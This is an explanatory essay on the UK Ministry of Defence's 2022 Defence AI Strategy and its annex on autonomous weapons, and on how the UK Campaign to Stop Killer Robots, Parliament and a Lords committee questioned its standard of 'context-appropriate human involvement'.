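# The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and the 2022 Defence AI Strategy

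## What the Ministry of Defence committed itself to in June 2022

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system uses sensors to select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Governments have discussed such weapons at United Nations meetings in Geneva since the mid-2010s, usually under the name lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), and they disagree about which, if any, the law should forbid. The UK Ministry of Defence set out a new position on 15 June 2022, in a one-page annex to a policy paper on military artificial intelligence. The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that the United Nations Association – UK (UNA-UK) coordinates, responded the same day. The campaign wants a treaty and a firm rule about human control, but the ministry did not offer a treaty and proposed a test to apply case by case.

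### A drone, and the law around it

One example comes from the ministry's own 2011 doctrine, which described an unmanned aircraft that patrols an area, looks for a particular type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The doctrine added that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire on the strength of its own sensors. That step would make it an autonomous weapon system, because a person would choose only the type of target and the area to search, and would no longer decide on each target. *Killer Robots* (2013), by the UK non-profit Article 36, drew attention to the passage.

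The doctrine said such an attack could be "entirely legal", provided the software weighed the legal principles properly, but that some of those principles would be very hard for a machine to apply. The organisation Article 36 pointed out that a few weapons, including ship-mounted anti-missile systems, already worked in roughly this way.

These principles come from international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict. The ministry lists four: distinction, necessity, humanity and proportionality. Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. There is no formula for deciding how much harm is excessive.

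States must settle part of this before a weapon enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from which the organisation took its name, requires them to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. In Britain, military lawyers carry out this check, called a weapons review. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), lawyers reviewing a remotely piloted aircraft need to know what data the crew does and does not see, how the aircraft performed in tests, and how long it takes to respond to a command. The ministry does not publish the reviews.

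The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons take place in a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single state can hold up an agreement.

### The strategy and the policy paper

The UK Ministry of Defence published two documents in June 2022. The *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) is a plan for adopting AI across the whole organisation. Its four objectives are to make defence "AI ready", to adopt AI "at pace and scale", to strengthen the British AI industry that serves defence, and to shape how AI develops worldwide. Most of the detail concerns skills, data, procurement and careers. The shorter policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), covers how to do all this responsibly and includes an annex on autonomous weapons, Annex C.

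The Ministry of Defence's case starts from what other countries are doing. In the strategy, the ministry wrote that realising the benefits of AI and countering its use by others "may be" one of the most critical strategic challenges of our time; in the policy paper, it wrote "is". It argued that AI shortens the time available for decisions until some threats demand a response at machine speed, that adversaries more willing to take risks will probably use AI in ways Britain would find unacceptable, and that a country that holds back will fall behind them. The strategy's examples are weaker than this argument. One is a Russian uncrewed jet whose "level of artificial intelligence" rests on Russia's own claims. Another is the explosive boat with which Houthi forces damaged a Saudi frigate in 2017, though the ministry conceded that such craft may only follow GPS waypoints. The forecast does not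 depend on those two cases, however, and the strategy records over 200 AI research programmes in British defence alone.

To explain its approach to safety, the Ministry of Defence borrowed the computer scientist Andrew Ng's description of AI as the new electricity. People planning a ship or a headquarters decide what they want an electrical system to achieve, without first debating whether it can be safe, and engineers deal with the hazards through design, manufacture, use and disposal. The ministry wanted to treat AI the same way. It said that safe outcomes would come from "Defence-wide processes", and that limits imposed at the start would risk being "arbitrary, constraining and habitually out-dated".

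The ministry's position has some merit, since a rule about a particular technique can become outdated and a ban on "AI in weapons" would cover many uses that nobody objects to. But the ministry acknowledged "important differences" between AI and electricity, and two of them weaken the comparison. Electricity doesn't select targets, and the ministry warned later in the policy paper that some AI systems may behave unpredictably, especially in new or complex surroundings. Despite its preference for process, the ministry also fixed at least one limit in advance. In the strategy, it promised that humans would keep political control of Britain's nuclear weapons "at all times", however its strategic systems used AI.

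For everything else, the default is human-machine teaming, in which people and software share a task according to their strengths, with software processing large amounts of data quickly and people judging incomplete and changing situations in the light of values such as fairness. The ministry denied that "more autonomous" necessarily means "more capable", and it expected commanders to get most of the speed and accuracy they need without giving the software "problematic levels of discretion or judgement". It did not think teaming required constant supervision, because a defensive weapon may have to fire faster than a person can react.

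The policy paper's boldest claim is that it "might be unethical not to use AI". The paper discusses this idea only briefly, but a stronger argument for it is possible. AI can take soldiers out of dangerous jobs. In a letter to UNA-UK, the UK Ministry of Defence (2021) had also argued that technology which helps forces comply with IHL would better protect people who are not fighting. If a system spared civilians whom a tired crew would have killed, refusing to use it would need a justification. However, the ministry offered no evidence in either document that any weapon would do this.

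### The five ethical principles

Annex A of the policy paper contains five principles, which the ministry wrote with the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation after consulting outside experts. They apply to all military AI, from payroll to weapons, and do not change existing legal duties.

- Human-centricity: those responsible must assess a system's effects on people, good and bad, over its whole life. "People" includes the targets of military action.
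- Responsibility: particular humans must answer for what a system does, and the means by which they control it must be clear.
- Understanding: the people who work with a system must understand it well enough for their role, and its designers must make that possible.
- Bias and harm mitigation: those in charge must look for unexpected biases and harms and reduce them, including ones that appear as a system learns or moves to a new setting.
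- Reliability: a system must demonstrably be reliable, robust and secure. (The version in CDEI's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), the centre's post of the same day, adds "safe".)

The responsibility principle matters most for weapons. It addresses the worry about a "responsibility gap", in which software makes or shapes a decision, something goes wrong, and no commander can fairly be held to account because none of them really made the decision. The Ministry of Defence answered that humans are "unique moral agents" and must always be responsible for the ethical use of AI. In practice, someone must state how humans control the system and the limits of that control. Someone must also own the risk at each stage, from development through any redeployment to scrapping, and this can extend to the companies that built the parts. Finally, nobody may deploy the system without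 clear lines of accountability, and the designated duty holder should not accept that accountability unless satisfied that he or she can exercise control "commensurate with the various risks".

That last requirement has some force because it gives a named person grounds to refuse. But that person cannot tell from the principle how much control is enough, because it sets no minimum and the level "will vary" with the context and the system.

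### Annex C

The annex has five paragraphs. In the first, the Ministry of Defence calls autonomy in weapons one of the most significant concerns about military AI, notes that states have debated it at the UN expert group, and introduces the UK's position.

In the second paragraph, the Ministry of Defence pledged that Britain had no "fully autonomous weapon systems" and "no intention" of developing any. It wrote that AI can give a weapon "some measure of autonomy", meaning that the weapon can decide and act towards a goal within defined parameters. But it called it "not acceptable" for a weapon to find and strike its own targets "without context-appropriate human involvement". Such involvement includes limits set beforehand as well as live supervision.

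The ministry called the absence of suitable human involvement unacceptable, so a weapon that selects its own targets may be acceptable if people have set its limits suitably. The two halves of the sentence presumably refer to the same weapons, but the annex does not define "fully autonomous", so the reader has to infer the connection. "No intention" describes present plans and is much weaker than a prohibition.

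The ministry went further in the third paragraph. It said that AI in weapons "can and must" be lawful and ethical, which confirms that it welcomes AI-enabled weapons as such. It then opposed any country, including Britain, creating or using systems that lack "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" across their whole lifecycle. The word "meaningful" and the reference to the lifecycle are both new. Under the lifecycle wording, humans must be involved from design onwards, but decisions made long before an attack can also count as involvement. The ministry reasoned that using a weapon without such involvement could not satisfy the fundamental principles of IHL or the ministry's own ethical principles. On this view, using such a weapon would already be unlawful.

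The paragraph ends by saying that human responsibility "cannot be removed", however autonomous the system, and that the UK will "always clearly establish" who holds authority, and therefore responsibility, when its forces deploy weapons that incorporate AI. This is among the firmest commitments in the annex. It guarantees that someone will be responsible, but not that this person could foresee what the weapon would do. The ministry was franker about this difficulty in 2017, when it wrote that holding a commander responsible assumes the system will keep behaving predictably after the order, and that predictability probably falls as the mission and its surroundings grow more complex.

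The last two paragraphs are about diplomacy. In them, the ministry said that the UK would work with allies, that global governance was difficult, and that agreement on definitions of full or partial autonomy would be hard to reach. It said any approach must leave room for technical progress, resist circumvention and include all the key actors. The ministry preferred "norms of use and positive obligations", meaning shared accounts of how to use such weapons lawfully, together with best practice and codes of conduct. It called the CCW expert group its "primary avenue". It also said that states should set out the characteristics that would make it "inherently impossible" for a system to comply with IHL. This concedes that good procedure cannot make some designs lawful, though the annex does not name any.

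In its 2021 letter to UNA-UK, the Ministry of Defence said that British weapons "will always be under human control" and that none would be able to attack targets without it. Annex C uses the word "involvement" instead of "control". The difference may be smaller than it looks, because in 2017 the ministry already counted setting the parameters of an automatic mode as a form of human control.

### The earlier definition

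The Ministry of Defence had made the pledge before the annex, in almost exactly the same words, in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2), a 2017 manual for commanders and planning staff. There, however, it went on to explain that such systems did not yet exist and were not likely to "for many years, if at all".

Under the ministry's definitions, no such systems existed. The manual distinguishes automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system responds to its sensors by following predefined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and can use that understanding to choose among courses of action without depending on human oversight.

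After its small technical step, the drone compares sensor readings with a type of target and fires when they match, without any understanding of what the commander hopes to achieve. The manual's definitions make it automated, along with any other weapon that follows a list of rules, however long the list and however little anyone supervises the weapon. To count as autonomous, a machine would have to take an order such as "keep the enemy off this road without turning the village against us" and work out for itself what to do. The ministry itself said that no such machine existed, so its promise not to develop one did not rule out anything that anyone was then building.

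Other governments set a much lower threshold for calling a weapon autonomous. Professor Christian Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* to a House of Lords committee, noted that the United States has since 2012 applied the term to any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The drone meets that test easily. Dr Tom Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the same committee, criticised the British wording for setting a possibly unattainable bar and for departing from the definitions many other states use. The organisation Article 36, in *Shifting definitions* (2018), argued that the pledge therefore "could appear progressive without actually applying any constraint" on weapons of steadily greater autonomy.

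In April 2018 the Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence also called the ministry's definition "clearly out of step" with the rest of the world's and wanted it changed within eight months, as the organisation Article 36 reported in *Lords AI committee*. The ministry replied, in a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Defence*, that the CCW expert group had not yet agreed on a definition. In a 2018 concept note on human-machine teaming, the ministry kept the old definition but allowed that autonomy is a more useful term for a relative capability to accomplish a task. Article 36 welcomed this as a "subtle" shift.

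Annex C follows that looser usage, with its "some measure of autonomy". The ministry has since withdrawn the 2017 manual but kept the pledge, which was written for an all-or-nothing idea of autonomy and now appears in a text that treats autonomy as a matter of degree. It is unclear how autonomous a weapon must be to count as "fully" autonomous. In another written answer, also in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Defence*, the ministry stated the pledge and then explained what it would ensure "when deploying autonomous weapon systems", so the pledge evidently doesn't cover all autonomous weapons. The second Lords committee, which dealt with AI in weapon systems, proposed a definition of "fully" much like the American one. In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), the UK government declined to adopt it, or any other official definition, "at this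 time".

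## How the campaign answered

Much of the campaign's written response to the policy paper repeated earlier requests. The campaign had been asking ministers for a treaty and a clearer account of human control since at least 2020.

### The coalition and its earlier letters

The campaign is the British branch of an international coalition that had 172 member organisations in 65 countries by April 2021. UNA-UK coordinates the campaign and sits on its steering committee with Amnesty International UK, the organisation Article 36, Drone Wars UK (which monitors and opposes the military use of drones) and WILPF-UK, the British section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. Academics and technology experts belong to the wider network.

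In its *Submission to the 2020 Integrated Review* (2020), sent to the officials reviewing British foreign and defence policy, the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called for a treaty covering every weapon that uses sensors to decide when to apply force. The treaty would ban weapons that target people and those that nobody can meaningfully control, and require states to keep the rest under meaningful human control. Under that last rule, Britain could presumably keep some weapons that fire by themselves, such as a ship's anti-missile system.

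On 20 November 2020 the campaign wrote to the Defence Secretary, Ben Wallace (the text is in the organisation Article 36's *Letter to the UK government*). The signatories praised a British working paper for the Geneva talks and agreed with it that responsibility and human dignity are the main reasons to keep people in control of force. But they worried that Britain put too much weight on control during research and development and too little on particular decisions in battle. They asked what evidence supported the "humanitarian benefits" that the government expected from automating parts of targeting. They also asked whether policy had changed, since General Sir Nick Carter, then head of the armed forces, had just told Sky News that a future army of 120,000 might include 30,000 robots.

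A joint unit of the Ministry of Defence and the Foreign Office replied on 4 January 2021. According to the campaign, the officials agreed that international talks should focus on human control. Their only statement about the benefits was a general one about helping forces comply with international humanitarian law.

In March 2021 the government promised at least £6.6 billion for defence research and development over four years. The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in *The Integrated Review and the risk of AI weapons* (2021), complained that this spending was going ahead in an "ethical vacuum". It recommended a "thorough consultation process" for the AI strategy the ministry was then preparing.

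Baroness Goldie, a defence minister, used the phrase at the centre of Annex C before the strategy was published. On 1 November 2021 she told the Lords that British forces do not use lethal systems "without context-appropriate human involvement" (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons Systems Debate*, 2021). A month later the campaign's five steering committee members wrote to ministers again, calling for a treaty (UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, letter to Government, 2021). They were "alarmed" that Britain seemed to have retreated from its pledge not to develop fully autonomous weapons to a "highly caveated" position, and asked whether a human would always be "in the loop" when forces decided to use lethal force.

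The complaint about a retreat from the old pledge was slightly awkward because Article 36, whose Elizabeth Minor signed the letter, had argued in 2018 that the pledge might not constrain anything. The request to explain the new phrase was better founded, and the ministry had still not explained it when it put both the phrase and the pledge into Annex C.

### The June statement

The campaign's "initial reaction" of 15 June 2022 began with the points it welcomed. The government still recognised a line that machines should not cross, and now accepted that ethics as well as law should help determine where it lies. The government had also dropped its old definition of full autonomy, which the campaign called "sci-fi-esque" because it directed concern at machines in the distant future and away from weapons close to production. Finally, it had promised that there would always be human authority,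 responsibility and accountability when force is used.

Most of the statement is criticism. The campaign objected that the ministry had not indicated how anyone would assess "context-appropriate human involvement", which "could mean almost anything". It argued that the military was in effect telling the public to "leave it to us", and that this was typical of a policy ministers had made without public consultation.

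Under the heading "What's missing?", the campaign said that meaningful human control requires people to limit how long and over what area a weapon operates, and to understand its target profiles, the patterns of sensor data it treats as targets. The campaign added that the ministry had not said whether machines may automatically fire on people.

On diplomacy, the campaign criticised the ministry for dwelling on the difficulty of global governance, for declining to suggest that new international law was needed, and for relying on the CCW, which the campaign described as deadlocked. But it saw one advantage in the vagueness of Annex C, which contained little that would stop Britain from joining a process led by other states.

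Two members of the steering committee published the statement, and their versions differ on law. UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* attacks the "mistaken premise" that binding rules would necessarily hold back AI. It ends by predicting that Britain will promote voluntary measures, such as a code of conduct, and arguing that these "are not sufficient" to protect civilians. The organisation Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"* does not include the paragraph on the mistaken premise. In this version, the campaign says that a "free-standing legal treaty process" may soon overtake voluntary initiatives, and hopes that Britain will join the states calling for binding rules.

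Neither organisation explained the difference, and the two endings are compatible. But the extra paragraph in UNA-UK's version attributes more to the ministry than Annex C contains. The ministry had written that any international approach must allow for rapid technological advancement, a condition that a well-drafted treaty could meet. It first gave the stronger reason, that a treaty would affect legitimate research, in a written answer later that year.

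### Who had the ministry consulted?

The UK Ministry of Defence could answer the charge about consultation by pointing to its policy paper, where it wrote that its five ethical principles came out of more than 18 months of work with over 100 expert stakeholders. It had held interviews, roundtables and workshops with participants including lawyers, civil society groups and frontline personnel. The CDEI, its partner in the exercise, said it had sought out people "critical of defence". In some workshops, academics, company staff and defence officials invented future scenarios for military AI and discussed how the government should respond to each.

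However, the ministry and its partner had chosen these experts, and the consultation covered principles for military AI in general. The ministry did not describe any consultation on Annex C. In Annex B of the same paper, it acknowledged that its AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which had helped to write the principles, "has not been involved" in making policy on LAWS. The campaign was therefore right about the lack of consultation, both with the general public and on the part of the policy that concerned it most.

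It is harder to say whether the ministry owed the public a consultation. Elected ministers answer for defence policy, and no government can discuss every weapon in the open, but Annex C contains no secrets. The ministry also warned in the policy paper that it could lose "public consent" if it handled the risks of AI badly, and it is hard to know what the public consents to without asking.

The campaign was less excluded than the phrase "leave it to us" suggests. Richard Moyes, the managing director of Article 36 and a signatory of the November 2020 letter, sat on the ethics panel. The Ministry of Defence's minutes of the *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2021) list him among those present on 26 March 2021, when members worked through a draft of the principles. They considered whether to say more about human control, and whether the ministry might be ethically obliged to develop some kinds of AI.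 The second idea resembles the later claim that it "might be unethical not to use AI". Moyes therefore had a chance to influence the principles, but the panel gave the campaign no say in Annex C.

The panel discussed LAWS on 5 July 2022, three weeks after publication. According to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Record of Decisions* (2022), one member found the British position cautious "and thus not world leading". Moyes argued that setting norms would give industry more certainty and Britain a geopolitical advantage, whereas "saying but not doing" would leave the country exposed to processes that other states developed. According to the record, defence suppliers had received the launch well but it was "not widely known outside Defence circles", much as one would expect if ministers had not attempted the "national conversation" the campaign wanted.

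Drone Wars UK obtained the papers of the panel's first five meetings under the Freedom of Information Act and published them in 2023. The ministry had planned to convene the panel every quarter, but the five meetings took place between March 2021 and April 2023, the last of them ten months after the fourth. Officials repeatedly said that the task was now to implement the principles, but fourteen months after the strategy appeared they had no finished framework for doing so, and one member had said there was "not yet a distinct sense of a clear direction". Members had repeatedly asked for openness, but the ministry refused to publish the minutes.

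Drone Wars UK concluded that the ministry's commitment was slowly waning, partly because increasingly junior officials were chairing the meetings. The Permanent Secretary, the ministry's top civil servant, chaired the first meeting, and a director general chaired the fifth. This is weak evidence because a director general had already stood in as chair at the second meeting. The long gaps and the missing framework are better evidence.

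Professor Mariarosaria Taddeo, a panel member from the Oxford Internet Institute, gave a similar account to the Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, Drone Wars UK reported. Taddeo supported the panel as "a step in the right direction", but said its members had so far only commented on drafts. Taddeo wanted other bodies to have "a stick", meaning the power to veto or review operations.

That committee reported in December 2023 and saw "no sign of a move towards democratisation of this debate", according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). It asked the ministry to publish the panel's membership and minutes and to widen the panel's remit to cover the practical use of the principles in armed conflict. The ministry now publishes minutes. The panel's eleventh meeting, on 3 December 2025, was its first since February, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel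 Minutes* (2025). Officials asked for ideas on refreshing the 2022 policy, and members, who still included Moyes, asked to meet more often.

The ethics panel may have ended before the new policy appeared. Drone Wars UK reported in 2026, in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, that the Ministry of Defence had replaced it with an "AI Expert Advisory Group". That August, the ministry's website still described the panel as though it were active.

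### Two other reactions

Drone Wars UK belongs to the steering committee, but it judged the 2022 documents much more harshly than the joint statement did. In December 2022 it published a paper, which it summarised in *Fine words, Few assurances*. It called the ministry's approach to the hazards of AI "conservative, unambitious, and lacking in commitment", and suspected that officials had "ticked a box" so that they could point to an ethical policy whenever challenged. It also rejected the argument that controls would hinder research, pointing out that governments already control encryption and parts of nuclear, biological and chemical science without stifling the underlying work.

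The suspicion about motives is hard to test. The slow implementation supports it somewhat, but large ministries are often slow even when they are sincere.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, responded much more warmly a week after the launch. Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues wrote its response, *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, with researchers from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They welcomed the ministry's promise to consider "extreme and even existential risks", its plans for better testing, and its willingness to talk to potential adversaries. They also disclosed that they had commented on earlier drafts of the ministry's strategy and that several of its commitments reflected their recommendations. They were therefore partly praising their own advice, and their access is further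 evidence that the ministry consulted chosen experts while the public waited.

Most of Whittlestone and colleagues' concerns were about safety engineering, and they did not discuss Annex C. They thought the ministry's existing safety rules, which it repeatedly said it would apply to AI, would often be insufficient. A system that keeps learning after deployment poses a very different problem from a simple statistical model that engineers fit once and then leave alone. They feared that the drive to adopt AI "at pace" would get ahead of the methods for checking it, and they suggested that a separate part of the ministry provide independent assurance.

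The group admired the strategy but came close to the campaign's position on one point. It accepted that the ministry would have to make some decisions case by case, but wanted the ministry to lay out "some considerations and red lines in advance". The campaign's central objection to Annex C was that it contained no such red lines.

### The questions in Parliament

Jeremy Quin, the Minister for Defence Procurement, had announced the strategy in a written statement, promising in *Defence AI Strategy Launch* to "transform the culture of defence". A written statement gives members of Parliament no opportunity to question the minister. On 21 June, during an exchange about Ukraine, Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former Defence Secretary who worked with the campaign, asked why the ministry had chosen to "slip out" the strategy and its companion document on ethics, and when the Defence Secretary or the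 Prime Minister would come to Parliament to answer for them (Parallel Parliament, *Ukraine*, 2022). Baroness Goldie promised to make inquiries and said she personally thought a debate would be "interesting and very useful".

Lord Browne had some reason to expect better. The previous November he had proposed an amendment to the Armed Forces Bill that would have required the government to review what AI in weapons meant for its forces. He withdrew it, but during the debate the minister promised to engage with parliamentarians and civil society on the subject, according to UNA-UK's *Summary of recent UK parliamentary engagement on autonomous weapons*.

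Some members of an informal cross-party group then met the minister and ministry officials. Afterwards, peers submitted nine written questions to get official answers on what remained unclear. UNA-UK dates the questions to August and September 2022, but Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2022) shows that a peer asked one as early as 21 July and that Baroness Goldie answered it on 4 August.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had chaired the earlier Lords committee on AI, asked at least five of the nine questions. In one, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022), he asked how the ministry would turn "context appropriate human involvement" into guidance that officers could use. The Bishop of Oxford asked three, recorded in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about autonomous weapons* (2022), about human supervision, a treaty, and the ethical problems of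 weapons that "are used to target humans". These questions covered the gaps that the campaign had identified in June.

When Lord Clement-Jones asked who would enforce the new policy, the government replied that it was still developing the frameworks. It mentioned "Accountable Officers", who would oversee AI work, and technical oversight by the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre. It was also exploring how the Defence Safety Authority, the ministry's safety regulator, would deal with AI. All of these belong to the ministry. The campaign welcomed the general commitment to scrutiny and a promise to keep talking to outside groups, but asked how Parliament or anyone else independent would examine the limits the ministry set.

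Open-ended requests for more detail had produced general replies, so the campaign advised its allies in Parliament to ask the government about specific cases, such as whether a weapon may use biometric data to select people as targets. It also hoped the House of Lords would hold a one-year inquiry into autonomous weapons. The Lords agreed, and their committee was taking evidence in 2023.

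## How much human involvement is enough

The campaign said in June 2022 that "context-appropriate human involvement" could mean almost anything. Ministers have never accepted this criticism, but they have not set a minimum level of involvement either. They have replied, in Parliament and at the UN, that weapons and battlefields vary too much for one standard, so people must judge each case. They add that people can control a weapon by setting its limits beforehand as well as by watching it.

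### What the pledge now means

Annex C did not define fully autonomous weapons. The United Kingdom's 2024 *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* defines them as weapons that operate "without context appropriate human involvement or outside of human responsibility and ...". The government also repeated that Britain has no such weapons and does not intend to develop any.

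Under that definition, the pledge is a promise not to build weapons that lack the human involvement the ministry considers suitable for their context. The ministry could build a weapon that searches for targets unsupervised for a whole day and still keep its promise, as long as it judged that people had set suitable limits. The words about responsibility add little, because the government also told the UN that human responsibility "cannot be removed" at any level of autonomy, which would mean that no weapon can operate outside it.

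The pledge still has some content. The government said that human involvement must produce enough "meaningful human control" to satisfy the ministry's policies, its ethical principles and international humanitarian law (IHL). Of these, only IHL sets a standard that doesn't refer back to the same phrase. So the firmest part of the pledge is that people must be able to use the weapon lawfully, which Britain was already bound to ensure.

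A vague standard can work if people can see how it is applied. English criminal law allows "reasonable" force in self-defence without listing which acts are allowed, and people learn what the word means because courts apply it in public and give reasons. The ministry keeps its weapons reviews secret, so outsiders can't learn from past decisions how it will make later ones.

### Preset limits as a form of control

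According to the policy paper, live supervision could be an "unnecessary and inappropriate constraint" on performance. In written question HL2032, the Bishop of Oxford asked when that would be the case, and whether a human would supervise any decision to take a life. Baroness Goldie replied, as recorded in Parallel Parliament, that involvement could mean live supervision or "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters". She gave the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, where the ship's defences may have to fire faster than a person can react.

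That is a good reason not to insist on constant supervision, but it does not answer the bishop's question about killing, because a hypersonic missile has nobody inside it. Baroness Goldie did not give the assurance. The campaign pointed this out in the analysis that UNA-UK published, but agreed with her that preset limits can amount to meaningful human control. It wrote that "the crucial issue is where these lines are drawn".

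Lord Clement-Jones asked in HL2086 how officers would find out which weapons and uses were acceptable. Baroness Goldie promised "further elaboration" of the concept and said that the findings of weapons reviews would go into the instructions for each system (Parallel Parliament). The campaign welcomed the procedure but objected that outsiders cannot see the reviews. In HL2088, which was about enforcement, Lord Clement-Jones also asked whether the ministry would turn its principles into specific standards. Baroness Goldie said only that officials were still working on this (Parallel Parliament).

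### What the campaign wanted to know

The campaign's alternative, meaningful human control, depends partly on what users know about a weapon's target profile. In *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, submitted to the Lords for the organisation Article 36 in April 2023, Minor explained that a profile only approximates a human idea such as "tank", so it will also fit some things that nobody meant to hit. Users therefore have to know what else fits. They also have to limit the area and duration of the search, because a commander's legal judgement is about a particular place and time, and gets worse as the weapon travels further and waits longer.

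Laura Nolan, a software engineer who has worked with the campaign, told the Lords a story that shows why limits set in advance can fail. A pilot on a training flight selected a dummy missile and fired it. The aircraft had a simple automatic system that switched to another tube if the chosen one was blocked, so it launched a live missile instead. The rule was sensible in combat, but the system could not detect that this was an exercise. Nolan, who gave her evidence on 29 June, had heard the story from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson (House of Lords, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

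To get past general phrases, Minor gave the committee twelve yes-or-no questions for the government. The organisation Article 36 had first published them in 2019 and had already put them to ministers. Five are about whether a kind of system or situation is acceptable, such as a weapon whose target profile can change after activation without human approval. The other seven are about whether a rule is reasonable, such as one that users should set how many times a weapon may fire in a single attack.

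### A ship and a town

The Royal Navy's Phalanx gun resembles the ministry's example of a ship defending itself. Once its crew activates the automatic mode, it can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles without immediate supervision, and it can reportedly track six targets at once, according to Watts.

The other case is a hypothetical loitering munition, a small expendable aircraft that circles until it finds something to attack. An officer draws a boundary around a town, chooses "military truck" as the profile and sets a six-hour limit. The aircraft then flies out of radio contact and dives on the first vehicle that matches. Five of Minor's questions distinguish the two weapons fairly well.

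| Question, adapted from Minor | Ship's missile defence | Weapon searching a town |
|---|---|---|
| Does it identify people as targets? | No | No, but drivers and bystanders would die |
| Do users know what else might match the profile? | Largely: other fast aircraft nearby | Doubtful: lorries, buses, fire engines |
| Are similar civilian and military objects mixed together? | Rarely, on the open sea | Yes |
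| Is the area small enough for a legal judgement? | Yes, the airspace around the ship | Probably not |
| Does that judgement come shortly before the attack? | Yes, if the crew activates it for a known threat | Not after several hours |

The ship passes both the campaign's test and the Ministry of Defence's. In its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024), the ministry wrote that an engagement at sea or a high-speed defensive air system might warrant more autonomy than "a complex urban environment" would.

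Even this easy case has hazards. Burt's *Written Evidence (AIW0008)*, submitted for Drone Wars UK, lists failures of highly automated air defences, including the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and two attacks by Patriot batteries on friendly aircraft in 2003. Burt argued that automation had turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors. But the captain of the American warship that hit the airliner ordered the launch himself, so the incident also supports the ministry's view that having a person present at the moment of firing is not enough.

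The ministry's test is harder to apply in the town. The ministry's comparison with the sea implies that the officer should allow the weapon less autonomy there, but not how much less. The boundary, the time limit and the choice of profile are all operational parameters, and the earlier tests and legal review are human involvement too. A cautious commander would refuse to launch, while a bolder one might approve the flight, and it would be hard to show from the published policy which had misread it.

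The campaign's test gives a clearer answer. Minor proposes a rule that nobody should use a weapon that will attack both civilian and military objects where they are intermingled. If the weapon's target profile also fits delivery lorries, this rule would forbid using it in the town. Minor also proposes that the legal judgement must be made close enough in time to the attack to be relevant to it. A judgement made five hours earlier may no longer be relevant, because a convoy may have left and an ambulance crew may have parked in its place.

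However, the campaign's test also requires judgement. Minor did not say how many hours or square kilometres are too many, and the test relies heavily on words such as "sufficient". If the officer cut the search to ten minutes over an isolated depot, the same aircraft might pass. The test's main advantage is that an officer using it knows which facts to establish and which of them rule out an attack. The government's 2024 submission to the UN lists some of the same considerations, including the physical environment and "temporal factors", but only as things that "shape" human involvement, and it does not require a limit on any of them.

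### Weapons that target people

The campaign would ban autonomous weapons that target human beings, however carefully people limited them. In written question HL2031, the Bishop of Oxford asked whether the government had assessed the ethical problems these weapons raise. Baroness Goldie replied, as Church in Parliament records, that the government was "very aware" of concerns about the misuse of AI, then discussed international norms and good practice. The campaign noted that she did not say whether anyone had made such an assessment.

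Answering a more specific question that November, about weapons that identify people by biometrics or by perceived gender, race or age, Baroness Goldie wrote that systems relying on "only" those features were "very unlikely to comply" with IHL (Parallel Parliament). This was the closest ministers came to answering Minor's first two questions. But her answer does not rule out a weapon that combines body shape with, say, a rifle or a uniform, and it does not prohibit even the systems that rely only on those features.

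The campaign's main argument is about dignity. Minor wrote that weapons that automatically select people treat them as objects, and called this "digital dehumanisation". Lord Hamilton of Epsom raised a difficulty with this argument on 27 April 2023 (House of Lords, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He asked Verity Coyle of Amnesty International whether she would scrap Phalanx, given that an attacking aircraft would have a person in it. Coyle replied that missile defences already operate under international humanitarian law. When the chairman concluded that she would ban it, she said, "If it is targeting humans, yes."

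Minor's proposed ban would not cover Phalanx. She would prohibit systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", and Phalanx reacts to the aircraft, whoever is flying it. Nolan later told the committee that the campaign was not asking anyone to give up missile defence. But distinguishing between people and aircraft would protect a soldier on foot and not a pilot, and it is not obvious how the dignity argument justifies the difference, since both would be killed on the basis of a calculation from sensor data.

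Taniel Yusef, who coordinates the campaign's work with technology developers, made the practical argument to the Lords that people are much harder to profile than "a big piece of metal" and that a person's status as a lawful target can change instantly. Unlike a missile, a soldier can be wounded or surrender, and then gains the protection of the law while looking much the same to a sensor.

### The Lords inquiry and the reply

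The Lords committee that took this evidence heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions. Some contributors thought the ministry's phrase had promise. Professor Enemark, a critic of the old British definition, told the committee that the concept "could get some traction" and that the government was at least being constructive, though the work of defining it "has yet to be done". Yusef was less patient and wanted to know which contexts the ministry had in mind, who decides what is appropriate, how they measure it and who verifies the result.

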